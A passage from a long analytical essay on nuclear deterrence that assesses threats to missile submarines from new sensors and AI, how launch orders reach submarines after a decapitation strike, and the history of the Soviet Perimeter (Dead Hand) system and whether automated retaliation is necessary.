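Given the 2 per cent threshold from the previous section and a value of 0.9 for each of the three human links, the threat of retaliation stops deterring only when S falls below about 2.7 per cent. The attacker must therefore be more than 97 per cent sure of destroying every boat, which for eight boats requires about a 99.7 per cent chance of destroying each one. This assumes that one surviving boat could do unacceptable damage, which seems reasonable for a boat with 64 or 80 warheads.

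The weak point in this reassuring calculation is its assumption that each submarine's chance of being found is independent of the others'. Boats of one class share a design, so they may share a flaw that makes them audible. A spy who steals the patrol orders would have them for the whole fleet. A new kind of sensor that can find one boat can probably find the others.

In an extreme case, an attacker is equally likely to have a secret method that finds every boat or to be unable to find any. Each boat still has a 50 per cent chance of being lost, as in the first row of the table, but the chance of losing all eight rises from 0.4 per cent to 50 per cent.

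A milder case is more realistic. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy has made a breakthrough that gives it a 95 per cent chance of destroying each boat. Without the breakthrough, that chance is 5 per cent. The average risk to each boat is then 14 per cent. If the losses were independent, the chance of losing all eight boats would be about one in seven million. Because they all depend on the same breakthrough, the chance is 6.6 per cent, or about one in 15.

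So a fleet can look extremely safe when its owner assesses each boat separately, even though a single discovery could put the whole fleet at risk. Buying more boats therefore helps less than the first table suggests.

The 6.6 per cent figure is the owner's estimate, made without knowing whether the breakthrough has happened. An attacker that has made the breakthrough knows it has a 66 per cent chance of destroying all eight boats, which leaves a 34 per cent chance that at least one escapes. After allowing for the human links, the chance of retaliation is about 25 per cent, still some 12 times the threshold. For a country with a single boat at sea, the chance of retaliation would be under 4 per cent, much closer to the threshold.

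### When hiding failed

The Soviet Union's missile submarines were much less safe during the Cold War than most outsiders believed. Admiral David Jeremiah, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, later told interviewers that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Stefanick quotes his recollection that an American attack submarine was following every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Jeremiah was confident that the Navy could do something "quite serious" to the force at very short notice in almost any circumstances.

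Counting the missile submarines in port matters because it lets an attacker work out how many are at sea, and so whether it has found them all.

The American political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green used evidence of this kind in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) to argue that US intelligence had been far more successful against Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than scholars had assumed. They also argued that second-strike forces in general may be easier to threaten than the usual theory suggests. If they are right, a government can believe for years that its submarines are hidden while an enemy follows them.

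Keir Lieber and Daryl Press extended the argument to the present in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). They argue that states have protected nuclear weapons mainly by hardening and concealing them, and that better accuracy has weakened hardening while better sensors have weakened concealment. Accuracy matters mainly against silos. Submarines were never hard to sink once found, so the argument about them depends on sensors.

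The Soviet experience may have limited relevance today. American submarines could secretly trail Soviet ones for long periods because they were vastly quieter, and Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain that lead over Russia or China. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt with. It had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, and 50 in total by the end of fiscal year 2022. The history shows that submarines are not automatically safe, but it includes no example of anyone tracking a whole fleet of submarines as quiet as the American ones.

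### Will the oceans become transparent?

Forecasts about submarine detection differ widely, even among people with similar experience. On *Nukes and AI*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, Chris McGuire, formerly the State Department's lead expert on nuclear arms control with Russia, was "profoundly worried". McGuire argued that because AI is good at separating signals from noise, hunters will need much less signal, and nobody can count on hiding something hundreds of feet long over the next 5 to 10 years. McGuire would still build the Columbia class of missile submarines. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the National Security Council, didn't think such detection was close, but said that even a 10 per cent rise in risk might change how the United States deploys its weapons.

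Academic forecasts also differ widely. In *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues at the Australian National University warned that countering new detection methods might prove impossible. The blog post *Quantum sensors and vulnerable submarines* cites their date for when the oceans will become transparent, the 2050s, alongside a US nuclear policy review's finding that there was no known credible near-term threat to American missile submarines. In September 2025, City St George's, University of London, published a forecast that sensors may make the oceans as transparent by the 2030s as radar made the skies. By contrast, Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics one by one. Sanchez found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, that the improvement is gradual, and that a threat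 to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a slow, deep submarine gives off any signal that reaches a distant sensor. Better algorithms may eventually pick out such a signal if there is one, but even very capable AI can't pick out a signal that never reaches the sensor.

False alarms make weak signals especially hard to use. Suppose a satellite network divides 10 million square kilometres of ocean into one-kilometre squares, checks each square every hour, and makes one false report in a million checks. It would report 240 submarines a day that were not there. A less sensitive system would make many fewer false reports, but it would also miss more real submarines.

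**Satellites.** Radar satellites can sometimes detect the disturbance a submarine leaves on the surface. The effect shrinks when the wind rises or the submarine goes slower or deeper, and missile submarines patrol slowly and at depth. Lasers can penetrate a short way into the water but not through cloud, which covers the Taiwan Strait between 50 and nearly 80 per cent of the time. Stefanick found no evidence that either method could track missile submarines reliably in the open ocean.

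**Magnetic and quantum sensors.** A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, which existing sensors can detect from about 1 km away. *Quantum, Diplomacy, and Geopolitics* (2025) suggests that quantum sensors could eliminate the stealth that submarines have relied on for decades. Some researchers claim a range of 6 km, which would require a sensor 216 times as sensitive as existing ones because the distortion weakens with the cube of distance. That range would be useful in a strait or a bastion, but it is small compared with an ocean. 9DASHLINE's *Quantum sensors and submarine invulnerability* likewise concludes that these sensors will not threaten nuclear deterrence.

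Underwater drones could in principle follow submarines without risking a crew, but battery-powered ones run out of energy and diesel ones are noisy. Drones could save energy by handing the submarine over from one to the next, but nobody knows in advance where it will go, so they would have to be spread across the whole area it might enter. Stefanick calculated that if drones could signal to each other over 10 km, covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 on station, plus many more in transit or under repair. A signal that carried 10 km would probably also alert the submarine.

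**Seabed sensors** work best where submarines have to pass through a narrow gap. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom as an example, and Horowitz warns there that sensors in such places could weaken a country's confidence in its second strike. China plans a larger system, which Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes as a five-layer network meant to track submarines continuously across several seas. Asia Times reports that Chinese articles credit such a system with cutting the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, replied that this would take many linked layers of sensors and a great deal of data on how each target sounds. Even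 at a 5 per cent survival rate, there would be a 34 per cent chance that at least one of eight submarines survived, if the losses were independent.

A submarine's nuclear reactor constantly emits antineutrinos, which neither seawater nor shielding can stop. Hallsjö (2026), in *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos*, calculated that a 20,000-tonne detector in the Strait of Gibraltar would register on average 1.6 of these particles from a passing submarine, against 0.11 from other sources. If two detections set off the alarm, it would catch about half the submarines, with a false alarm in about one six-hour period in 180. About 80 such detectors across the Greenland–Iceland–UK gap, which is some 800 km wide, would give only a weak signal and, with the same alarm rule, nearly two false alarms a day. Slowing down would make a submarine even harder to detect, since in Hallsjö's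 main model halving the speed cuts the signal to a quarter.

Navies can also counter efforts to find their submarines. Russia's Rubin design bureau advertises an underwater drone, Surrogat, that imitates a submarine and has a range of about 1,400 km. A navy can play recordings of its own submarines through underwater loudspeakers, jam radar satellites, or cut the cables that connect seabed sensors to the shore. AI may also help by generating more convincing decoys. A sensor network big enough to cover an ocean would be visible long before it was finished, giving the other side years to prepare. Stefanick concludes that missile submarines should remain reliable second-strike forces for at least 20 years.

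The specific studies are more persuasive than the general forecasts because they specify what a sensor would have to detect and from how far away. McGuire names no sensor capable of finding the submarines. But Stefanick and Sanchez can assess only publicly described technologies, and navies keep their best methods secret, as they did during the Cold War. AI has also advanced quickly since Stefanick's text received security clearance in February 2024, though the physical limits it describes have not changed.

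Submarines may also be easier to find in some places than in others, as The Guardian suggested in 2025. Straits and shallow coastal seas could become dangerous for them while the deep ocean stays opaque. That would favour the United States, Britain and France, whose boats can reach deep water easily. China and Russia would be worse off if their enemies built the sensors, but the Chinese and Russian bastions are close to home, where the two countries' navies are best placed to install sensors of their own.

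### Missiles on trucks

Mobile land-based missiles, the other main kind of survivable force, are hard to find because they move. A launcher that drove off an hour ago may be anywhere within a wide circle. Russia has 198 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, which Kristensen and colleagues estimate could carry about 558 warheads.

Mobile land-based missile launchers are probably easier to find than submarines. Satellites and aircraft can search roads and forests directly, and Horowitz notes that drones could watch launchers for long periods while AI combines the reports almost in real time. Vaddi points out that an attacker with slightly outdated information might have to use two or three nuclear warheads on one launcher in a forest, whereas an armed drone circling nearby could strike as soon as the order came. Launchers parked in their garrisons are as exposed as submarines in port.

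Mobile missile launchers are valuable to a country that also has submarines mainly because the two forces fail for different reasons. An attacker that could find submarines with a new sonar would still need another method, such as drones, to find the launchers. If it had a 66 per cent chance of destroying every submarine and, independently, a 66 per cent chance of destroying every mobile launcher, its chance of doing both would be 44 per cent. A second kind of force therefore protects against a single breakthrough better than another submarine would.

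### If the submarines are gone

If McGuire is right and an enemy can destroy every missile submarine at sea, a machine that ordered retaliation after the attack would have nothing to fire. Doubts about submarines are therefore a poor reason to build such a machine. The remedies are measures that raise S, such as more boats at sea, better decoys and mobile missiles on land.

A machine could avoid this only by firing before the submarines were hit, which would require some warning of the attack. Radar and satellites can detect missiles heading for silos, but a computer ashore would get no such warning of a torpedo in the mid-Atlantic. It would have to act on weaker evidence, such as signs that an adversary was following several submarines, or the loss of one. Submarines are followed in peacetime and sometimes sink by accident. In October 1986, the Soviet missile submarine K-219 sank in the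 Atlantic with its nuclear missiles on board, three days after an explosion in one of its missile tubes. A machine programmed to fire when a missile submarine disappeared could have treated the loss as an attack.

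## Can a launch order reach the submarines after a first strike?

An attacker that cannot find the submarines might still keep their surviving crews from firing by killing the leaders ashore or destroying the transmitters that send the boats orders. This is the strongest objection to relying on submarines, because it holds even if every boat stays hidden. Of the four links, S stays high while A (the chance that someone with authority survives) or T (the chance that the order gets through) falls sharply.

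### The decapitation argument

John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution made the argument well known in a 1981 article, *Nuclear Decapitation*. He estimated that 50 nuclear weapons would probably be enough to stop the United States from directing its strategic forces to any coherent purpose. One modern Russian missile submarine carries about 64 warheads. He accepted that some submarine, bomber and missile crews might still retaliate on their own and do terrible damage. But he argued that attacking the command system offered a small chance of no retaliation at all, which might attract a government that already thought war was unavoidable.

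In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), Paul Bracken found that each superpower's warning sensors and forces had become so closely connected that, in a crisis, an alert on one side could set off an alert on the other. Each step would loosen peacetime controls, and at the highest alert many officers might be able to fire nuclear weapons. The president's role would then be more to restrain those officers than to order a launch. Killing the president might therefore cause the retaliation the attacker was trying to prevent.

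Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, examined the American command network in detail in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985). Blair concluded that analysts had spent decades counting the weapons that would survive an attack but had neglected the much weaker system for sending launch orders, so the usual figures overstated what the United States could do after a first strike. Blair also thought this weakness pushed the country towards firing early, while orders could still get out. As a remedy, Blair proposed a policy of "no immediate second use", with a command system strong enough to let leaders hold back retaliation for about a day.

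None of the three proposed giving the decision to a machine. Their evidence is more than 40 years old, and the Reagan administration responded to such worries with more mobile command posts and better protection against electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion that can destroy electronics. But Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, feared that both the "thick line", the peacetime command system, and the "thin line", the smaller part meant to survive an attack, could fail before leaders had chosen a response. Lowther, who had helped design courses on nuclear command for the US Air Force, offered an AI-based command system as one of four possible solutions.

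### How an American order travels

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, a rule that the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King’s Weapons* traces to a policy document of 1948. If the president dies, the power passes to a lawful successor. Hays describes what happens next, and the public outline is fairly simple:

1. The president or successor confers with the defence secretary and senior commanders, chooses an option from the prepared plans, and proves their identity with codes from a card.
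2. A command post turns the decision into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted order. The main post is in the Pentagon, and others can take over.
3. The command post sends the message by several routes at once, including satellites, ordinary radio and very-low-frequency (VLF) radio. Relay aircraft pick it up and repeat it to the submarines.
4. The submarine's crew checks the message against sealed codes on board. At least two people must confirm that it is valid before the crew prepares to fire.

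An attacker can aim at some parts of this route in advance, but would have to find others:

| Part of the route | Fixed | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | White House bunker | Air Force One, four E-4B aircraft |
| Command post | Pentagon, Omaha, Raven Rock in Pennsylvania | E-4B and E-6B aircraft, vehicles on the ground |
| Transmitter | VLF stations on shore | E-6B aircraft, satellites |
| Receiver | None | Submarines |

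The E-4B is a converted Boeing 747 that serves as a flying headquarters for the president and defence secretary. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy 2026) confirms that the Pentagon also has ground-mobile command posts, though very little about them is public. Satellites also move, but their orbits are predictable, and John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, called the large missile-warning satellites "big, fat, juicy targets".

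Hays points out that many of the fixed sites are clustered around Washington, Colorado Springs and a few other places, so a small attack could destroy several at once. Whether T stays above zero depends on the mobile parts.

### Radio through seawater

Submarines need special transmitters because seawater conducts electricity, which weakens radio waves very quickly. The field strength falls to 37 per cent of its value over a distance called the skin depth:

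δ = 1/√(π f μ σ)

Here f is the frequency, μ is the magnetic permeability of water (about 4π × 10⁻⁷ in standard units), and σ is its conductivity, about 4 siemens per metre for seawater. At 300 megahertz, a frequency typical of satellite radio, δ is about 1.5 centimetres. At 20 kilohertz, in the VLF band, it is about 1.8 metres. A sensitive receiver can still use the VLF signal ten metres down, where about 0.4 per cent of the field strength remains. A deeper submarine can receive the signal by floating a long wire or a buoy near the surface.

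Lower-frequency radio waves reach deeper into seawater. Until 2004, the US Navy ran a transmitter at 76 hertz, where the skin depth δ (the distance over which the signal's amplitude falls to about 37%) is about 29 metres. It transmitted so slowly that the Navy could do little more with it than tell a submarine to come up and listen for a longer message.

The drawback of VLF is the size of the antenna. A 20-kilohertz wave is 15 kilometres long, so shore stations need masts hundreds of metres high, which nobody can hide or put in a bunker. Relay aircraft solve the problem by trailing a wire about five miles (8 kilometres) long, roughly half a wavelength, and flying in tight circles so that much of it hangs down.

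VLF is also slow. Submarines cannot reply over it, so the sender has to repeat the order without knowing whether anyone has received it.

### What a crew can do in silence

Shore stations broadcast to submarines all the time, so a crew would notice if the broadcasts stopped. The crew could then listen on other frequencies, move to where reception was better, or raise an antenna to try a satellite, at some risk of being seen. It could also stay hidden. The exact procedures are secret.

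An American submarine crew apparently cannot take silence as permission to fire. Hays finds no public evidence that the submarines carry anything like Britain's letters of last resort, in which the prime minister tells a captain what to do if all contact is lost.

Technical controls back up the rule. When Steinbruner was writing, the officers of an American missile submarine could fire without a code from shore if enough of them cooperated. The 1994 Nuclear Posture Review, a Pentagon policy study, called for coded controls on the submarines by 1997. These controls weakened one of Steinbruner's reasons for thinking that a decapitated country might still retaliate, because a crew that never receives the code can no longer launch on its own. The "always" side of the always/never problem now depends more on T than it did in 1981.

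### The relay aircraft

Sixteen E-6B Mercury aircraft relay launch orders to the submarines, under a mission called TACAMO, for "Take Charge and Move Out". The E-6B also serves as a flying command post called Looking Glass, which carries a general or admiral and has equipment that can launch land-based missiles from the air. The Air Force kept one Looking Glass aircraft in the air at all times during the Cold War but ended that practice in 1990. An aircraft waiting on a runway needs warning to escape an attack, just as a bomber does.

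The Navy plans to replace the E-6B with the E-130J Phoenix II, a version of the propeller-driven C-130 Hercules transport. Earlier C-130s flew the mission from 1963 to 1993, according to Naval Aviation News' *New TACAMO Mission Aircraft E-130J Named Phoenix II* (2025). The new aircraft will only relay orders to submarines, so the Air Force will need another aircraft for Looking Glass.

As of December 2026, the E-130J is still far from service. The Navy accepted the first basic airframe on 15 October, according to Seapower Magazine's *Navy accepts first C-130J-30 for next-generation TACAMO fleet* (2026), but contractors must still install the radios and other mission equipment. Singsit (2026) reports in *Northrop Grumman wins $1.1bn US Navy contract for E-130J test aircraft* that the Navy awarded the company a further $1.13 billion on 25 November for three test aircraft and their first spare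 parts.

The programme is also late. Trevithick (2026), in *Navy's New 'Doomsday Plane' Delayed*, reports that the decision to begin production has slipped by about a year, to April 2029. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, attributed the delay to the difficulty of fitting the equipment into a C-130, and contractors are trying to make it lighter. Operational testing will not begin before June 2033, according to TWZ's *Navy 'Doomsday Plane' Fleet To Almost Double In Size With New E-130Js*. The Congressional Research Service says the Navy is extending the life of the E-6B to fiscal year 2038, which leaves about five years between the start of testing and the E-6B's planned retirement.

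The E-130J will fly lower and more slowly than the E-6B, so it will take longer to reach its station. But more aircraft should survive an attack, because the E-130J can use small and rough airfields that the E-6B cannot, and the Navy wants 31 of them, including six pre-production aircraft. If each aircraft had an independent one-in-ten chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escaped would be 81 per cent for a fleet of 16 and 93 per cent for the 25 production aircraft. The chances would be independent only if the aircraft were spread out, but the E-6Bs operate mainly from one base in Oklahoma, where a single warhead could destroy every aircraft on the ground.

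### A missile that carried an order

The United States once had another way to send launch orders after its ground stations were destroyed. Cortino and Murphy describe the Emergency Rocket Communications System, developed in 1961, as a device on a long-range missile for broadcasting them. In the system's later form, a few Minuteman II missiles in Missouri carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. A crew would record the order and fire the missile on a high arc, and the transmitter would broadcast the order to forces across a huge area for up to about half an hour.

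The signal was in the UHF band, which hardly penetrates seawater, so it could not reach a submerged submarine directly. A relay aircraft could have received it and repeated it on VLF. That would have been useful if an attack had cut every other link between the surviving leaders and the aircraft.

The Air Force retired the system in 1991, when President George H. W. Bush took the Minuteman II force off alert and satellites had taken over much of the system's purpose. It is a good example of a remedy for a weak T that leaves the decision to people, because the missile made an order more likely to arrive but somebody still had to give it.

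### Days instead of minutes

A submarine commander can wait weeks after an attack for a launch order. American missile submarines spend an average of 77 days at sea at a time, so a boat halfway through its patrol could wait for more than five weeks. In that time a successor could take office, technicians could repair a transmitter, and aircraft that had scattered to civilian airports could take off again. The command system would therefore have many chances to reach the submarines, though most discussions of decapitation treat it as if it had only one.

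Suppose the attack cuts all contact, and that on each later day there is a chance c of restoring it for long enough to send an order. The chance of success within n days is then

T(n) = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

If c is only 10 per cent a day, T is 52 per cent after a week and 96 per cent after 30 days. With the other three links at their baseline values, an attacker facing the 2 per cent threshold used earlier needs to keep T below about 2.5 per cent. Over 30 days, that would require holding c below 0.1 per cent a day. The attacker therefore has to destroy the command system and then prevent anybody from repairing it.

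Blair also wanted the command system to let a government wait. A government has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning if it is confident that it can still get its orders out a week later.

### Where waiting fails

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that c stays constant. Contact may become harder to restore over time, as fuel runs out and crews tire, and the attacker can strike again. If c starts at 10 per cent and halves every day, T never rises above about 19 per cent, however long the submarines wait. That would still deter the attacker in the example, but by a much smaller margin than 96 per cent would.

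Damaged shore stations would probably stay out of action for an entire patrol. A repair crew might restore power or replace a burnt-out circuit, but it could not rebuild a VLF mast in a few weeks in a country short of fuel, machinery and uncontaminated ground. Sending the order would then depend mostly on aircraft. The E-6B can fly for about 15 hours without refuelling and about three days with it, while a submarine can wait for weeks. Hays notes that the E-4B and the E-6B depend on air bases, tanker aircraft and safe airspace, and an enemy could attack all three. After the first few days, the aircraft would need somewhere to land, which is the best reason for the Navy to prefer one that can use a short, rough runway.

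Satellites could fail together too. Nuclear explosions at high altitude disturb the upper atmosphere and can block or scramble radio signals for a time. Cyberattacks could affect several routes at once.

Presidential succession is easier to plan than to carry out after an attack. American law names 18 people who can take over from the president, starting with the vice-president. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that at least one did would be 85 per cent. But most of them work in Washington, so one attack could kill nearly all of them. The government keeps one successor elsewhere during major events such as the State of the Union address, but this helps only if the attack comes during one of those events. Evacuation may also fail. Hays recounts that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, ordered unannounced evacuations of the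 White House in the late 1970s, which exposed serious weaknesses.

Two survivors might also both claim the presidency. The law lets the Speaker of the House displace a cabinet member who has already taken over, and some constitutional scholars think that members of Congress should not be in the line of succession. If a cabinet secretary ordered retaliation and the Speaker then emerged from a shelter and cancelled it, officers would have to decide whom to obey. A milder confusion over who was in charge arose in 1981, even though Washington was undamaged and its telephones worked. After a gunman shot President Reagan, Secretary of State Alexander Haig told reporters "I am in control here", although he was not next in line and the vice-president was alive on an aircraft.

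Delay could also lower W, the chance that the person in charge decides to fire. Anger may fade, and the attacker can use the time to threaten the remaining cities. The attacker may also keep hunting the submarines, which are somewhat easier to find when they come shallow to listen for orders. These effects are hard to measure, but they mean that waiting several weeks carries some risk.

Other nuclear states may have less time to send a launch order and fewer ways to send it. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* considers the growing vulnerability of command systems outside the United States a greater danger than the condition of the American system. Most nuclear states could not afford the four E-4Bs, 16 relay aircraft and chain of VLF stations that the United States has.

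### Losing the authority or losing the channel

An attack may kill everyone authorized to order a launch but leave a working transmitter, or it may leave a president alive in a bunker with no way to reach the submarines. An automated system can issue the order in the first case, but in the second it can't get the order to the submarines either (see the arithmetic for the four links).

A machine ashore would also create new weaknesses. If it were in a bunker, it would be one more fixed site that an attacker could destroy or cut off. American crews need a code to launch, so the machine would have to store that code or be able to obtain it. That would create a new way for the code to be stolen or to be released by a software fault.

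An extra relay aircraft or a revived communications rocket would raise T without creating those weaknesses. The Congressional Budget Office expects the United States to spend $154 billion on its nuclear command system between 2025 and 2034.

Automation might still be useful if an attack kills the leaders who can order a launch but leaves the communications link to the submarines intact. This case is narrow because the transmitters most likely to survive are on aircraft with people aboard. Hays writes that the senior officer on a Looking Glass flight can direct nuclear operations if the ground command posts fail, under secret rules for passing authority down. If those rules are good enough, the aircrew could send a human order and would not need a machine to generate one. A machine would help only if the attack had killed every successor and the surviving aircrews had no authority to order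 a launch.

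## Why did the Soviet Union build Perimeter when it had missile submarines?

Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, was a Soviet system for retaliating after an attack had killed the country's leaders. No other publicly known system comes closer to automated retaliation. It went on duty in 1985, when the Soviet Union had roughly 60 missile submarines and more than a thousand missiles in silos. If survivable forces make such a system unnecessary, the Soviet Union should not have needed Perimeter.

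Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the Soviet missile forces who helped build it. David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, a history of the Cold War arms race, recalled in West Hawaii Today (2012) that Yarynich cautiously shared details with Bruce Blair, the former American launch officer, in the early 1990s. Blair then revealed the system in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), a New York Times article.

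### How Perimeter worked

In peacetime, Soviet missiles could not fire even if ordered to. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that the national leadership first had to issue a "preliminary command", which connected the channels that would carry the launch order. Leaders could issue it early in a crisis because it did not order a launch. It also authorized at least one reserve command post to order retaliation later, under certain conditions.

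Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, an article for Wired that draws on interviews with Yarynich, sets out what would have happened next:

1. A senior official switches Perimeter on during a crisis.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions.
3. If the sensors register an explosion, the equipment tests whether any link to the General Staff's war room still works. If one does, and between about 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, because somebody who can order retaliation is presumably alive.
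4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.
5. If those officers decide to fire, command rockets take off from hardened silos and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

The command rockets did the same job as the American rockets that carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book edited by Podvig, says the command rockets would transmit for 20 to 50 minutes as they flew over the missile fields. Missiles in silos could then launch without any action by their crews.

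On this account, the rockets raised T (the chance that the order gets through) and the reserve command post raised A (the chance that someone with authority survives). W, the chance that this person decides to fire, still depended on the officers in the bunker. Yarynich stressed this to Thompson, saying the people there "can—I would like to underline can—launch".

The Soviet Union tested much of Perimeter's launch chain on 13 November 1984. According to Blair, the General Staff sent a message containing part of the missiles' unlock codes from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to an SS-18, a large intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked both launches,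 which were 40 minutes apart and looked like an ordinary test.

The test showed that the radio links worked, but not who would have decided whether to retaliate in a real war. Blair wrote in 1993 that the radio station needed only a small team for "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest of the apparatus was "totally automated". In Yarynich's account, people decide whether to retaliate rather than just operate the equipment.

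### Was it ever fully automatic?

Former Soviet officials contradicted one another on this when BDM, an American defence contractor, interviewed them in the early 1990s:

- Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, described a system that would launch every missile automatically once its sensors registered light, radiation and pressure.
- Andrian Danilevich, who advised the chief of the General Staff on doctrine, said the military had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Better early warning, and missiles that crews could launch at shorter notice, had also made it unnecessary.
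- Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee adviser on arms policy, said the Dead Hand was working by the early 1980s but was not completely automatic.
- Viktor Surikov, deputy director of a missile research institute, said that engineers had designed an automatic system but that Marshal Akhromeyev had turned it down, on Korobushin's advice.

So Korobushin described as real a system that, according to Surikov, Korobushin had helped to stop.

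The 2001 chapter describes an original, automatic design in which leaders would activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack. If its command post received no order to stop within a set time, the command rockets would launch by themselves. A leader could cancel a false alarm, but only if the cancellation got through. The chapter reports that planners worried about being unable to stop the process, and that the Soviet Union apparently never deployed Perimeter in this form.

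The best evidence is an internal Central Committee paper from 1985, which Podvig published in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). In it, Oleg Belyakov, the head of the department that oversaw the arms industry, complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" that leaders would activate in a crisis. Perimeter went on duty that year. Belyakov is unlikely to have asked for a fully automated system if the country already had one, and he had no obvious reason to mislead colleagues in a secret paper.

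The later accounts are less independent than they look, because Yarynich was a source for Blair, Hoffman and Thompson, and the 2001 chapter relies heavily on Blair and Yarynich. Podvig is confident that the command system never operated in the automatic mode, but says that no outsider knows how much freedom the officers at the reserve post would have had. The 2001 chapter leaves open the possibility that planners reserved a guaranteed launch for a very deep command post then still under construction beneath Yamantau, a mountain in the Urals.

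Some of the disagreement is about words. In a study of how nuclear war could start by accident, RAND calls the Dead Hand an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. That description covers both a computer acting alone and a system that relies on three officers in a bunker.

The Soviet Union most likely designed an automatic retaliation system, rejected it, and built one that automated nearly everything except the decision to retaliate. This partly supports the claim that a country with survivable forces does not need a machine to make that decision. But the planners seem to have rejected the automatic version mainly because it was dangerous, and Belyakov still wanted one.

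### Its condition today

Perimeter probably still exists. Thompson said in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) that it was in place but "on lower alert". Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in 2011 that it was working. A Russian news agency reported in November 2018 that Russia had modernised it, according to the translation in Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*. The Moscow Times (2020) reported that President Putin had told officials to keep upgrading the nuclear command system "no matter how modern and advanced" it already was.

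None of these statements shows whether a person still makes the final decision. Russia's published doctrine has changed since Soviet times and has explicitly allowed launch on warning since 2020. Podvig thinks the basic procedures have probably stayed the same, because the Soviet Union's reasons for planning to retaliate after an attack still apply.

### Fear of losing Moscow

The Soviet Union had decided to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating well before it had Perimeter. In the late 1960s, rival missile designers argued so bitterly over strategy that people called the dispute the "small civil war". Podvig recounts that a government commission settled it by recommending that the country keep its missiles in hardened silos and retaliate after an attack had landed. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the silos, so Soviet planners were fairly confident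 that many would survive.

The Soviet Union did not need many of its missiles to survive an attack in order to retaliate. One Soviet document that Podvig cites assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive, and that those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

But the surviving missiles would be useless without an order, and Soviet authority was highly centralised. Even a missile that could not destroy a silo could destroy the Kremlin. According to the 2001 chapter, retaliation might have become impossible if an attack had eliminated both the top leadership and the central command post. Perimeter's conditions for passing authority to the bunker closely match this danger, which is good evidence that its designers had decapitation in mind.

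The Pershing II, an accurate American missile that many accounts link to Perimeter, cannot be why the project started. The missile arrived in West Germany in December 1983, but Blair dates the scheme to the 1970s, and flight tests of the command rockets began in 1979. The Pershing II may have made Perimeter more urgent, as Thompson reports that after its deployment Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between detecting an attack and the attack's arrival.

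Blair (2014) later argued that during the Cold War neither superpower could risk riding out an attack, because both command systems were so easy to decapitate. This seems to conflict with Podvig's account of Soviet plans, but the two are compatible if Perimeter was meant to make riding out an attack feasible.

### Why the submarines were not enough

The Soviet Union's large submarine fleet did not solve the problem that Perimeter addressed, because a submarine that escaped an attack would still have needed someone to order it to fire. This suggests that survivable weapons are not enough on their own.

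Soviet planners may also have doubted that their submarines would survive, since American attack submarines were following them. There is little direct evidence that this was why they built Perimeter. Yarynich and Podvig explain the system by the danger to leaders and communications, and a system for ordering retaliation would have been no use to submarines that the Americans had already sunk.

Perimeter mainly served land-based missiles, which carried most of the Soviet Union's strategic warheads. Its rockets flew over the missile fields and sent orders straight to the silos. According to the 2001 chapter, submarines could probably receive the signal too, directly or through relay stations.

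The Soviet Union, and later Russia, dealt with submarine communications in other ways. Blair reported in 1993 that Russia was still building command posts deep under the Urals, with hardened antennas for sending orders to submarines far below the surface. Yarynich had worked on a similar problem for the land-based missiles. In November 1983 he spent ten days in a flooded tunnel inside a Ural mountain, testing whether a radio signal could get out through the rock, and found that it could. These projects improved communications without changing who would decide to retaliate.

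### Whom did Moscow distrust?

McGuire, the former State Department official, gave a different explanation on ChinaTalk in 2026. He argued that Russia automated because it did not trust its people to use the weapons and had a less professional military than the United States. American crews train extensively to carry out a president's order, and the government has planned for decapitation. McGuire concluded that removing the human decision would add substantial risk for the United States with very little benefit.

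Perimeter's command rockets could fire missiles without their crews, which fits this explanation because a crew that refused to launch could not have prevented retaliation. But this ability would also have helped if the crews were dead or their communications cut, which was the danger the designers were preparing for.

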